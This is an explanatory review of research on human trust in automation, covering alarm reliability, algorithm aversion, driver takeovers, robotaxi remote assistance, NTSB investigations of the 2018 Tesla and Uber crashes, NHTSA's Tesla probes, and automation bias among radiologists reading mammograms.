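Even a good warning system for rare events will usually produce more false alarms than true ones. For example, a collision warning might detect 99% of hazards and sound in 1% of safe situations. If one situation in 1,000 is hazardous, 100,000 situations will produce 99 true alarms and 999 false ones. Only about 9% of the alarms are true, and drivers learn from experience that most are false.

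Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) tested how people respond to such odds by giving students alarms of differing reliability during another task. Most of the students responded to roughly the same share of alarms as were true, which psychologists call probability matching. This is a poor strategy when the alarms all look alike. If 9% of collision warnings are true, a driver who responds to a random 9% of them will ignore about 91% of the real hazards. By the threshold formula, she should respond to all of the warnings if ignoring a real hazard is more than about ten times as bad as reacting to a false warning, and to none of them if it is less.

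False alarms also slowed people's responses in an experiment cited by Lee and See, but a rumour that false alarms were rarer than they really were counteracted the effect. People were reacting partly to the system's reputation. Designers can make false alarms rarer by requiring stronger evidence before the system sounds an alarm, but it will then miss more real hazards. Those misses do the most harm when the operator treats silence as a sign that all is well.

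### Seeing an algorithm make a mistake

People may also reject advice because they hold machines to a higher standard than humans. In *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), participants forecast outcomes such as how well business students had done, judging from their applications. A statistical model forecast the same outcomes with smaller errors on average. Only some participants were first shown how the model performed. All participants then chose whether their bonus would depend on the model's forecasts or a human's.

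In the first of these experiments, most participants who had not seen the model perform chose it over the human, while most who had seen it perform chose the human. This effect persisted even when participants saw the model outperform a person, because they had also seen it make mistakes. They lost confidence in the model faster than in a person who made larger errors.

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found the opposite preference in *Algorithm Appreciation*. Their participants made an estimate, such as a stranger's weight from a photograph, then received advice and could revise their answer. Everyone received the same number, but some were told that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from people. The measure was the weight on advice:

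weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

A score of 0 means ignoring the advice and 1 means adopting it. In one experiment, the average score was 0.45 when participants believed the advice came from an algorithm and 0.30 when they believed it came from people. At those averages, someone who first guessed 70 kg and was then advised 80 kg would move to 74.5 kg if they believed the advice came from an algorithm and to 73 kg if they believed it came from people.

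The two sets of results are compatible. Logg and colleagues' participants had not seen the algorithm fail, and Dietvorst and colleagues' participants also favoured the model until they saw it fail. Logg and colleagues also mostly compared an algorithm with other people, and participants preferred it less strongly when they had to choose between its estimate and their own. People can also compromise when they revise a number, but not when they choose a forecaster.

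Lee and See describe an earlier finding that people who expect automation to be perfect may abandon it when they discover that it isn't. High initial trust can therefore lead people to rely on automation too much while its mistakes stay hidden, and too little once they notice one.

### The hardest work with the least practice

People sometimes accept wrong advice because they can no longer do the task well enough to recognise an error. *Ironies of Automation* (1983), by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, describes this problem in industrial plants. She argues that designers automate tasks because they consider people unreliable, but leave people the parts that the designers could not automate. Operators must then monitor a process in which almost nothing happens, a task people do badly, and take over when something goes wrong.

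A takeover needs more skill than ordinary operation because the situation is abnormal and the operator must first work out what has happened. Yet automation has removed the daily practice that maintained her skill. Bainbridge also argued that if a company installs a computer because it decides better or faster than a person, the person cannot check each decision by repeating the work and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable.

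The problem may not show in the first generation of operators, because they learned the task by hand. Their successors won't have that experience, and they will need more training because they so rarely have to step in. Bainbridge supported this argument with examples rather than a controlled experiment, but researchers have since measured a loss of skill among doctors who perform colonoscopies with AI.

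### Which findings hold for modern AI?

Automation bias occurs with language models as it did with cockpit gauges. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists*, a 2026 article, cites a randomised trial in which a language model's wrong advice biased physicians' diagnostic reasoning. In Choudhury and colleagues' experiment, nurses and physicians accepted half of the wrong recommendations. These were commission errors of the kind Skitka counted.

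The balance between trust and self-confidence also seems to hold for generative AI. *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Hao-Ping Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 319 people who used these tools at work. Those with more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking, and those with more confidence in themselves reported more. The survey relied on people's accounts of their own thinking, so it supports the older experiments but doesn't replace them.

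Checking has changed more since Skitka's experiment, in which students had gauges that were independent of the aid and always right. A language model can supply reasons and sources with its answer, so an operator who reads them may feel that she has verified the answer when she has only read the AI's argument for it. In the CORA experiment, physicians gave up correct answers far more often when a cited source seemed to support the wrong one.

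Experience may also be a less reliable guide with AI than it was with older machines. Operators of a simulated plant could learn that a pump controller had a constant error and allow for it. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the abilities of general-purpose AI as "jagged", meaning that leading systems can excel at difficult tasks and fail at some that look easier. A person who has watched an AI solve a hard case may reasonably but wrongly expect it to manage a simple one.

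### What weighs most on a driver, a doctor and a commander

Drifting attention is the main danger for a driver supervising partial automation. She must spend hours monitoring a car that is nearly always right, while her phone and passengers distract her. Bainbridge's problem makes this worse, because she may have to take over in heavy rain or at a confusing junction after months of hardly steering. False warnings are the most likely reason for her to ignore a true one.

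A doctor has more time and practice, so the effort of checking matters more. She can verify a flagged scan or a proposed diagnosis, but she doesn't have time to do so thoroughly for every patient. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* notes that automation bias is reportedly strongest when a machine reports that a case is normal. But when software raises many trivial alerts, she may dismiss an important one too.

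A commander often has little time for lengthy checks and gets incomplete feedback, so his trust must rest more on the system's stated purpose, its reputation and his staff's confidence in it. Extra people may help less than he expects. In a second experiment, Skitka compared 48 students working alone with 48 pairs and found that the pairs made no fewer errors of omission or commission. The second member of each pair also had arithmetic to do, much as staff officers have other duties.

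Experience could make people more likely to reject an algorithm's advice. Logg and colleagues found that national security professionals gave such advice less weight than lay people did, and made less accurate forecasts as a result.

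## How do drivers decide when to take over from the car?

Suppose a self-steering car is following a lorry on a motorway, and the lorry changes lanes to reveal a broken-down van. The driver has to notice the van, understand that it is stationary, decide whether the car will avoid it, and brake or steer if she thinks it won't. Someone driving by hand skips the third step, because she has to avoid the van herself.

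At Level 2, a driver may get no signal to take over, because a car that has failed to detect an obstacle drives towards it as smoothly as it would along an empty road. At Level 3, the driver is allowed to look away from the road until the car issues a takeover request. This request is a recommendation, which she can reject by continuing to read, for example.

### How long a takeover takes

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 experiments involving 4,556 participants. The experiments timed drivers from a takeover request, or from the appearance of a hazard, until they braked, steered or pressed a button. The average was 2.72 seconds, during which a car at 120 km/h travels about 90 metres. Averages for individual test conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

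Drivers take over more slowly when they have more time. The slowest average came from an experiment that gave people a 60-second countdown. The average was 2.25 seconds in scenarios where a collision was at most eight seconds away or the researchers had asked for the fastest possible reaction, and 3.95 seconds where there was no threat of a collision or the driver had at least 15 seconds. People with time to spare check their mirrors and adjust their seat, so a slow takeover can be a careful one, while some of the fastest involve dangerously hard braking or steering.

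Zhang and colleagues also estimated the effect of each factor with the others held constant. In their baseline case, a Level 3 car sounds a takeover request less than about eight seconds before a collision. The driver is looking at something other than the road, is holding nothing, and has no other traffic to consider.

| Change to the starting case | Estimated average takeover time |
|---|---|
| None | 2.15 s |
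| Driver is holding a device | 2.71 s |
| Request makes no sound | 2.66 s |
| Driver must allow for other traffic | 2.58 s |
| Driver has no visual task | 1.95 s |
| Request also vibrates against the body | 1.80 s |
| Car is at Level 2 | 1.62 s |

The effects multiply in this model, so a driver holding a phone in traffic would need about 3.25 seconds. Experiments that compared people with and without a handheld device found a larger delay, 1.33 seconds on average. Much of this delay is physical, because moving the arms back to the wheel can take longer than perceiving and understanding the request. Age had no consistent effect.

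People responded about a second faster to their second takeover than to their first. This makes the laboratory averages seem optimistic, because many experiments tested the same person repeatedly, while a real emergency may be a driver's first takeover in months. Nearly all the experiments also used simulators, and the averages left out people who never responded. Crashes depend on the slowest drivers, so Zhang and colleagues decline to derive a safe warning time from their figures. They cite one earlier review that judged less than seven seconds too short for a fully distracted driver, and another that considered ten seconds adequate.

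### Watching an obstacle and still hitting it

Takeover time can be measured only if the driver decides to take over. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018) studied how drivers make that decision without warning. On a Swedish test track, 106 Volvo employees, none of whom worked on automation, each supervised a car running special software. The software steered and kept a steady distance behind a lead car, mostly at 70 km/h. After it had driven almost faultlessly for half an hour, the lead car swerved around an obstacle, either a car-shaped balloon or a full rubbish bag, leaving the driver about three seconds to respond. An attentive driver could have glimpsed the obstacle through a bend about ten seconds earlier.

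Thirty of the drivers received only brief instructions to supervise, and their car braked by itself. Eleven of them looked away from the road for more than eight seconds at a time, and one was asleep when the obstacle appeared.

The other 76 drivers had more detailed instructions and a system of reminders to watch the road, but their car did not brake. Twenty-one of them (28%) hit the obstacle. The reminders had largely succeeded in getting drivers to spend more time looking ahead. Sixty of the 76 had also had half an hour of training, with videos, which explained that the car would not detect objects on the road, but 16 of them still crashed.

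Reminders to keep their hands on the wheel didn't help the trained drivers either. Nine of the 30 who received reminders crashed, compared with seven of the 30 who did not. Pipkorn, Victor and Dozza (2021) examined the responses of the 76 drivers more closely in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation* and again found no effect of the hands-on-wheel requirement.

These drivers saw the obstacle and knew that something had to happen, but not that they had to act themselves. Eleven of the 16 trained drivers who crashed said they realised too late that they needed to intervene. One recalled, "At first I thought, no it might handle this".

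A driver who waits to see whether the car will brake has less time left to act. When the car did brake for the first 30 drivers, it started two seconds before impact. A driver who waited until then and felt no braking would have had two seconds left, slightly less than the 2.25 seconds drivers took on average in Zhang and colleagues' most urgent scenarios. She might still have swerved in time, but only if she was quicker than average.

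Half an hour of smooth driving had given the drivers good evidence that the car could keep its lane and its distance, but not that it could avoid a rubbish bag. Several who crashed still said they had trusted the car because it had driven steadily. Those who crashed rated their trust in the car to handle the obstacle at 6.2 out of 7 on average, compared with 3.8 among those who avoided it, though drivers gave these ratings only after the event.

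Looking away still mattered, since six of the 16 trained drivers who crashed had glanced off the road in the last five seconds, compared with about three of the 44 who didn't crash. The 28% figure isn't an estimate for public roads, because the track had no other traffic, test leaders sat in the car, and some participants said that hitting the target probably wouldn't have been dangerous.

*Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* (2026) reports a newer simulator experiment that supports the same conclusion. Automation had no consistent effect on when drivers first looked at a hazard, but with it on they made their first relevant manoeuvre later and closer to a collision. When driving by hand, most of them acted before the hazard had fully developed.

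### What changes with experience

Drivers on public roads have months to get used to a car, and in-vehicle camera studies suggest that they supervise it less over time. Reagan, Teoh and colleagues (2021), in *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial*, lent cars to 20 people, half of whom had a Volvo that could keep itself centred in its lane. After a month with that feature, drivers were more than twice as likely as at the start to show signs of disengagement, such as using a phone or taking both hands off the wheel.

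In 2024 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, reported a similar trial with 14 people who had never used Tesla's Autopilot. In a month they drove more than 12,000 miles with it and set off 3,858 attention warnings. Most responded before the warnings escalated. But the longer they used Autopilot, the sooner they took their hands off the wheel after a warning stopped. They were learning what the monitoring system required, which doesn't necessarily teach drivers when the car needs help.

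Both groups were small, and a month with a borrowed car may not predict how an owner behaves after three years. Drivers may also save their phone use for easy stretches of road, so more of it doesn't prove bad judgement. The risk is that the road becomes more difficult while the driver is still holding the phone.

### Taking over when the car would have coped

*A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* (2024) draws on interviews with 103 people who used Tesla's Autopilot or Full Self-Driving. They took over when they expected the car to fail, but also when its driving felt unnatural, or when they were frustrated or worried about what passengers and other drivers would think. For example, a driver may take over out of embarrassment when the car hesitates at a junction, even if it is driving safely.

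Some rejections were accidents. The car checks for hands on the wheel by sensing a slight turning force, and a driver who applies too much force switches off the automated steering. One driver said, "It's very hard to sometimes not accidentally disengage Autopilot". A log of takeovers therefore overstates how often drivers distrusted the car. In other cases the car ended the session because the driver had ignored its prompts, which is not evidence of distrust.

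Braking for no reason is a particularly visible mistake. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation in 2022 after receiving 354 complaints in nine months about Teslas that braked unexpectedly. A driver with another car close behind can reasonably decide not to use the feature, even if it usually drives well, but she may also give up help she would have needed on a different road.

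Drivers accept some kinds of assistance more readily than others. In *Crash avoidance and driver assistance technologies – Are they used?*, Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2018) inspected cars brought to dealerships and found front crash prevention switched on in 93% of them, but lane-keeping systems in only 51%. A later IIHS check of newer cars found lane systems switched on in 87%, so drivers may have turned off the earlier systems more because the designs were irritating than because of a settled dislike of automation.

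How much safety a driver loses by switching off a feature depends on the feature. IIHS research found that automatic emergency braking roughly halves how often cars hit the vehicle in front, so a driver who disables it after a false alarm gives up a large benefit. The loss is much less certain for partial automation, because in 2024 IIHS found no convincing evidence that it prevents crashes beyond those that emergency braking and similar features already prevent.

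A single needless takeover is usually harmless, but not always. In Victor and colleagues' first experiment, six of the 30 drivers steered away from an obstacle even though the car was stopping for it. Four of them said they wanted to follow the lead car into the oncoming lane. That lane was empty on the test track, but on a public road, steering into it could have turned a safe stop into a head-on collision.

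Whether taking over in worrying situations makes a driver safer depends on how good the car is. Suppose, with invented figures, that one in 1,000 hasty takeovers causes a crash, and that taking over prevents 80% of the crashes the car would otherwise have. If the car would crash in one of every 100 situations that worry the driver, 1,000 takeovers prevent eight crashes and cause one. If a better car would crash in only one of every 2,000, the same number of takeovers prevents 0.4 crashes and still causes one. Taking over then does more harm than good, but the driver can't easily notice this.

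### When the car asks a person for advice

Robotaxis reverse these roles, with a remote worker making recommendations that the driving software may follow or decline. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) describes how a car can send the worker a question about which lane is closed when it encounters an unusual arrangement of traffic cones. The worker sees live video from the car's cameras and a 3D model of what it has detected, and can rewind the footage. She can answer the question, tell the car to use a particular lane, or draw a suggested path. The software keeps checking the car's surroundings and may stop the car instead of following her advice.

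Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 of these workers are on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or roughly one for every 43. That is feasible only because they answer requests and don't watch each car continuously. Waymo told Congress that its staff have never driven a car remotely on US roads. Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that some could move a stopped car out of a traffic lane at 2 mph, but have done so only in training.

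Other companies describe similar rules. Interiano (2026) writes in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* that Aurora's driverless lorries act on a suggestion only if they can find a safe way to do so. In letters to the same senator, May Mobility said its software can reject, adjust or delay a suggestion, and Motional said its cars often propose a plan that the worker approves or replaces. Tesla allows more human control, with staff able to drive a car remotely at up to 10 mph, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), a report from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey.

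All seven companies that Markey questioned refused to disclose how often their cars need help. Without that figure and a record of which advice the software rejected, outsiders cannot calculate how well it distinguishes good advice from bad.

Remote workers who assist driverless cars can make mistakes. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up children with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car sent a worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?", and the worker answered "No". The car then drove past the bus, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Nobody was hit, and five other vehicles also passed the bus illegally. A month earlier, Waymo had notified regulators of a software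 recall covering 3,067 vehicles, during a federal investigation into earlier cases of its cars passing school buses.

The car had made the right decision before it received the advice, then switched to a wrong one. For a human operator, this would count as over-reliance. Markey's office sees the case as a reason to doubt the companies' assurances that their cars ignore dangerous advice. Those assurances are more plausible for some kinds of advice than for others. A car can reject a proposed path if its sensors detect a pedestrian there, but it has much less basis for rejecting a fact that it requested because it was unsure.

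Markey's office also asks whether a slow connection gave the worker an outdated picture. Waymo says the median one-way delay is 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 milliseconds for those abroad. Delays that short seem unlikely to explain a wrong answer about a bus when the car was standing still, although the connection may have been slower than usual. The NTSB had not determined the cause when it published its preliminary report in March.

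Critics also question whether remote workers only advise the car. In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, Koopman objects that Waymo's description of the car as always "in charge" of driving doesn't rule out a human doing part of it. The school bus case partly supports this objection, since whether the car moved depended on a single word from the worker.

What the car does when nobody responds also matters. A commentary from Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society discusses Waymo cars that appeared to stop in intersections and traffic lanes during a power cut in San Francisco. It says that a car arguably belongs at Level 3, not Level 4, if it pauses in a live lane to wait for help when a human driver would not. Stopping is the cautious choice for the passengers, but it can block other road users. After a shooting in Austin, Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight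 on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) pointed to the limits of remote supervision when cars or the public need urgent intervention.

Passengers will be even less able to take over. In July 2026 American regulators cleared the way for some robotaxis to operate without steering wheels, and eventually without brake pedals, according to ABC News' *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels* (2026).

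## What have crashes shown about drivers' reliance on automation?

Investigators can seldom establish what a driver was thinking before a crash, but they can use the car's logs to work out what the car did, how the driver responded and how much time the driver had. Two of the best-documented crashes happened five days apart in March 2018. A Tesla driver died in Mountain View, California, and an experimental Uber car hit and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB, the federal board that looks for the causes of accidents but does not assign blame, investigated both.

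### Mountain View: a mistake the driver had corrected before

On 23 March 2018, a 38-year-old software engineer was commuting in a Tesla Model X. Autopilot, Tesla's Level 2 system, had been controlling the steering and speed for almost 19 minutes. Ahead of him, an exit lane split off to the left, leaving a widening triangle of paved road between it and his lane. A concrete barrier, shielded by a metal crash cushion, stood at the far end of the triangle.

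The NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* (2020) reconstructs the last ten seconds from the car's data:

- From 10 to 6 seconds before impact, the Tesla followed another car at about 65 mph, 25 metres behind it.
- At 5.9 seconds, about 170 metres from the cushion, Autopilot steered left towards the triangle. From then on, the car detected no force from the driver's hands on the wheel.
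- At 3.9 seconds, the Tesla was fully inside the triangle and no longer detected a car ahead, so it began accelerating from 62 mph towards the 75 mph that the driver had set.
- It hit the cushion at 71 mph. The car had given no collision warning, and neither the car nor the driver had braked.

Tesla's engineers thought Autopilot had probably lost track of the lane or followed a stronger line on the left, because the line on the right was worn. The collision warning didn't sound because Tesla had designed it to detect vehicles, not crash cushions.

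A driver looking ahead could have seen the car leave its lane, then traffic cones and a fallen barricade in front of the barrier. The driver had almost six seconds to react, more than twice the average takeover time in Zhang and colleagues' most urgent scenarios. But a game was open on his phone, and the phone's data use was consistent with online play. The NTSB could not tell whether he was holding the phone.

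He also knew about the fault. On 27 February and 19 March, Autopilot had steered left at what appears to have been the same place. Both times his hands were on the wheel, and he corrected the car within two seconds. After the second incident he texted a friend, in Chinese, that Autopilot "almost led me to hit the median again this morning". So ignorance of the system's limits cannot explain the crash. The game had also been active during his commute on 19 March, so he may usually have put the phone aside before this stretch and failed to do so on the day of the crash.

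The car's reminders were too slow to help. In those conditions, Autopilot let drivers keep their hands off the wheel for three minutes before the first visual alert, and the fatal manoeuvre took six seconds.

The NTSB named two probable causes: Autopilot steered into the triangle because of its limitations, and the driver did not respond because he was distracted, likely by the game, and relied too much on Autopilot. It found that the car's ineffective monitoring of the driver contributed to the crash. Another car had crushed the cushion 11 days earlier, and the state had not replaced it. The board concluded that the driver would most likely have survived if the cushion had been working.

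### Tempe: software and operator both miss a pedestrian

Uber had fitted a Volvo with software meant to drive a mapped route without help. The software was still experimental, so an employee in the driver's seat had to watch the road and take over in an emergency, much like a driver at Level 2. On the night of 18 March 2018, a woman pushed a bicycle across the road in front of the car, away from any pedestrian crossing. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) combines the software's records with video of the employee.

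| Seconds before impact | Software | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Has not yet detected the pedestrian | Looks down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 | Detects her, classifies her as a vehicle outside the car's path | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "other"; predicts that she will stay still or move along the next lane | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle, still outside the car's path | Looking down |
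| 1.5 | Classifies her as an unknown object partly in the lane; plans to steer around it | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Recognises an emergency; holds back braking for one second | Looks up about 1 second before impact |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages | Turns the wheel |
| 0 | | Car hits the pedestrian at 39 mph |

Each time the software reclassified the woman, it discarded the record of her movements, so it could not detect that she was crossing. Uber's engineers had also not designed it to account for people crossing outside crosswalks. They added the one-second pause because they feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently. They relied on the operator to act during that second, but the car did not alert the operator when the pause began.

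The operator's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She was looking down for 34% of the time the car was moving, and looked down 23 times in the last three minutes. She told investigators she had been using the car's tablet, but it recorded no interaction. She would have had a clear view of the pedestrian for at least 5.6 seconds. In a later test under the same lighting, a police officer in the car could see a colleague in similar dark clothing from almost 200 metres away.

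The operator had completed this route 73 times with the software driving, and Uber's fleet had done so about 50,000 times. Attention drifts in these conditions, yet Uber had cut the crew from two people to one a few months earlier. Uber could review video of its operators but rarely did, even though it had caught 18 of them breaking its phone rules in less than a year.

The NTSB concluded that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the software because she was distracted by her phone. It also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight and lack of measures against complacency. It found that the pedestrian's crossing while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing also contributed.

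Only the operator faced criminal charges. In 2019, Arizona prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber, and in 2020 a grand jury indicted her for negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Civil courts can divide responsibility differently. In the Benavides case, a Florida jury held Tesla partly liable for a death involving Autopilot.

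### The Autopilot investigation and recall

NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, which can order recalls, began investigating Autopilot after several Teslas hit emergency vehicles at the roadside. The NTSB describes one such crash in Culver City, California, in January 2018. The car ahead of a Tesla changed lanes to avoid a parked fire engine, and the Tesla accelerated into the fire engine. Victor and colleagues staged almost the same sequence on their test track.

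NHTSA examined 956 reported crashes before closing its investigation of Tesla's Autopilot in April 2024. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) excluded 489 of them because the data were insufficient, another driver was at fault, Autopilot was off or the crash was otherwise unrelated. In 211 of the remaining 467, the front of the Tesla struck something that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or hit less hard. In 145, the car left a slippery road. In the other 111, the car left the road after the driver accidentally switched off the automated steering. NHTSA found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse by the driver appeared to play a role.

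NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) reports how long the hazard was visible in 109 of the frontal collisions. It was visible for at least five seconds in 59 of them, and for at least ten seconds in 19. In 135 crashes with data on the driver's response, 82% of drivers either did not brake or braked less than a second before impact.

NHTSA concluded that the drivers were not sufficiently engaged. But some may have been watching the hazard and expecting the car to act, as in Victor and colleagues' experiment. Investigators can't tell from a log of late braking whether a driver was reading a message or waiting for the car to brake.

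NHTSA also criticised Autopilot for doing much of the driving while requiring little evidence that the driver was paying attention, and for having a name that suggested the driver was not in control. When a driver tried to adjust the steering, Autopilot's automated steering resisted and then switched off, whereas the other makers' systems that NHTSA tested paused and then resumed. Tesla's design could discourage drivers from helping to steer.

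In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars for a software update meant to strengthen the warnings and controls. By January 2026, 98.8% of them had received it, according to figures in NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). That figure doesn't show whether drivers became more attentive. On the day NHTSA closed its original investigation, it opened another into whether the update worked. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) cites 20 crashes in updated cars and notes that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it. The agency does not appear to have published a conclusion.

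### Investigations of supervised self-driving

NHTSA has since turned to Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which does more of the driving than Autopilot. In October 2024 it began investigating crashes in sun glare, fog and other conditions that obscure the cameras. In March 2026 it upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, which Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD* describes as the step that typically precedes a recall. The analysis covers 3.2 million cars, according to KSL's *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes*.

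Just Auto's *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe* reports nine incidents, one of them fatal, and six more crashes under review. In the crashes NHTSA (2026) had reviewed, the software either did not detect that the cameras' view had deteriorated or did not warn the driver until just before impact. Tesla's analysis indicated that a later update might have made a difference in three of the nine incidents. In July, NHTSA was still requesting information from Tesla (*Information Request ID EA26002-01*, 2026).

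A driver who sees fog or glare still can't tell how much the cameras detect, so she may fail to respond to a hazard because the system gave no warning (an omission error).

A separate investigation, opened in October 2025, concerns cars that broke traffic laws. According to Xinhua's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026), it covers 2.88 million cars and 58 reports, including 14 crashes that injured 23 people. In six of the crashes, a Tesla entered a junction on a red light and collided with another vehicle.

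Cars from other manufacturers have had similar crashes. The NTSB's *Partial Automation Investigations* describes two in early 2024, in San Antonio and Philadelphia, in which cars using partial automation ran into stopped vehicles. The Philadelphia crash was fatal and involved an alcohol-impaired driver, but the board also faulted Ford's implementation of its system and the limits of driver monitoring.

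### Why crash counts do not measure over-reliance

Crash records alone can't establish the rate of over-reliance, which is the share of the car's mistakes that drivers fail to correct, because they omit nearly all the mistakes that drivers do correct. The NTSB found that the driver killed in Mountain View had corrected two earlier errors, but only because it searched his logs after he died. A crash database would include only the error he failed to correct.

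The number of crashes caused by uncorrected mistakes depends on several quantities:

crashes = miles driven × mistakes per mile × share of mistakes left uncorrected × share of those that end in a crash

Two fleets can have the same crash rate even when over-reliance is ten times as common in one as in the other. Suppose each fleet drives 100 million miles and one in ten uncorrected mistakes ends in a crash. The first fleet's software makes 1,000 mistakes and its drivers miss 10% of them, which results in ten crashes. The second fleet's software makes only 100 mistakes, but its drivers miss them all, which also results in ten crashes.

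Companies also learn about crashes in different ways. Tesla's cars can report them automatically, but mostly when an airbag or similar device has deployed, and only if the antenna survives and there is a mobile signal. NHTSA found Autopilot crashes that these automatic reports had missed. Most other manufacturers it questioned rely mainly on customers to report crashes, so they may miss even more. The NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations* notes that no rule requires cars to record how their automation was operating.

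### Tesla's safety figures

Tesla has long published crash rates that favour Autopilot. For the third quarter of 2024, it reported one crash per 7.08 million miles with Autopilot in use and one per 1.29 million miles in Teslas driven without it, compared with a US average of one per 670,000 miles.

The comparison with the national average mixes different kinds of crash. Tesla mainly counts crashes in which airbags or similar devices deployed, while the national figure counts police-reported crashes. NHTSA found that airbags deployed in 18% of police-reported crashes. Applying that share to the national figure gives roughly one airbag crash per 3.7 million miles, which would reduce Autopilot's apparent advantage from more than tenfold to about twofold. The correction is rough because the national figure counts crashes, whereas Tesla counts its own cars involved in them.

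Comparing Teslas with and without Autopilot avoids that problem but doesn't account for the difference in roads. Suppose that automation had no effect on safety, and that cars crashed once per five million miles on motorways and once per million miles elsewhere. If drivers did 95% of their automated miles on motorways but only 20% of their manual miles, they would crash once per 4.2 million miles with automation and once per 1.2 million without it. The difference in roads alone would make automation look three and a half times as safe.

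Even after adjusting for road type, crash rates with automation on and off are hard to compare, because drivers choose when to use it. If they take over in heavy rain or at confusing junctions, the hardest miles count as manual. The crash rate with automation on also depends on both the car and the driver supervising it. A low rate could mean that the software seldom errs or that drivers are good at catching its errors, so it can't show how safe the car would be if they stopped watching.

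### Is there evidence of harm from rejecting a sound system?

To show that a driver caused harm by overruling the car, an investigator would need to know what the car was about to do and that it would have been safe. The harm is also hard to find in crash records, because if a driver turns off automation after a false alarm and crashes a month later, the police record an ordinary crash. There is little evidence of harm even from needless braking, which gives drivers a reason to turn automation off. NHTSA closed its investigation of the problem in July 2026, citing low demonstrated hazard, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026).

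In June 2026, a Tesla ran into a house in Texas and killed a woman inside. The driver told sheriff's deputies that he had been using automated driving assistance, according to TechSpot's *NHTSA opens new Tesla crash probe after Model 3 slams into home* (2026). Associated Press' *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (2026) reports that federal investigators later found he had pressed the accelerator to full speed, which overrode the software. The crash is only a possible example of a driver rejecting automation, because he may have mistaken one pedal for the other.

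The accidental steering overrides raise the same difficulty. Of the 55 such crashes that NHTSA studied in detail, 43 happened less than five seconds after the driver overrode the automated steering. Losing that steering evidently did harm, but these drivers seem not to have known they had switched it off. In a closer match, the operator on an earlier Uber test drive took over to avoid an oncoming car and hit a parked one. Nobody knows whether the software would have avoided both cars.

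The clearest evidence concerns engineers' decision to have the emergency braking built into Uber's Volvo, which could detect pedestrians, switch off whenever Uber's experimental software was driving. Volvo later simulated the Tempe crash with 20 variations in how the pedestrian moved. Its system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three, although the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. Uber and Volvo had considered the two systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise between conflicting commands. After the crash, their engineers solved both problems and left Volvo's braking on.

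## How do doctors respond to AI that reads images or raises alerts?

Researchers can tell more easily when a doctor has wrongly rejected an AI's advice than when a driver has, because a biopsy or a later scan can show whether the AI was right. They can also show many doctors the same images and decide in advance which suggestions will be wrong. In some experiments doctors did badly whenever the AI was wrong, while in others they ignored nearly all of its good advice.

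### Wrong suggestions on mammograms

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for classifying findings in breast images. Each mammogram came with a suggested category that appeared to come from an AI but was simulated. The first ten suggestions, which introduced the radiologists to the system, were all correct. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong.

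| Radiologists' experience | Number | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced group of radiologists, who averaged more than 15 years in the job, misjudged more than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong AI suggestion, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023).

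These figures don't directly measure over-reliance, because a radiologist who chose the wrong category after a wrong suggestion may have picked a different wrong category from the AI's. When the suggestion was right, being correct meant agreeing with it, so all three groups rejected correct advice about a fifth of the time.

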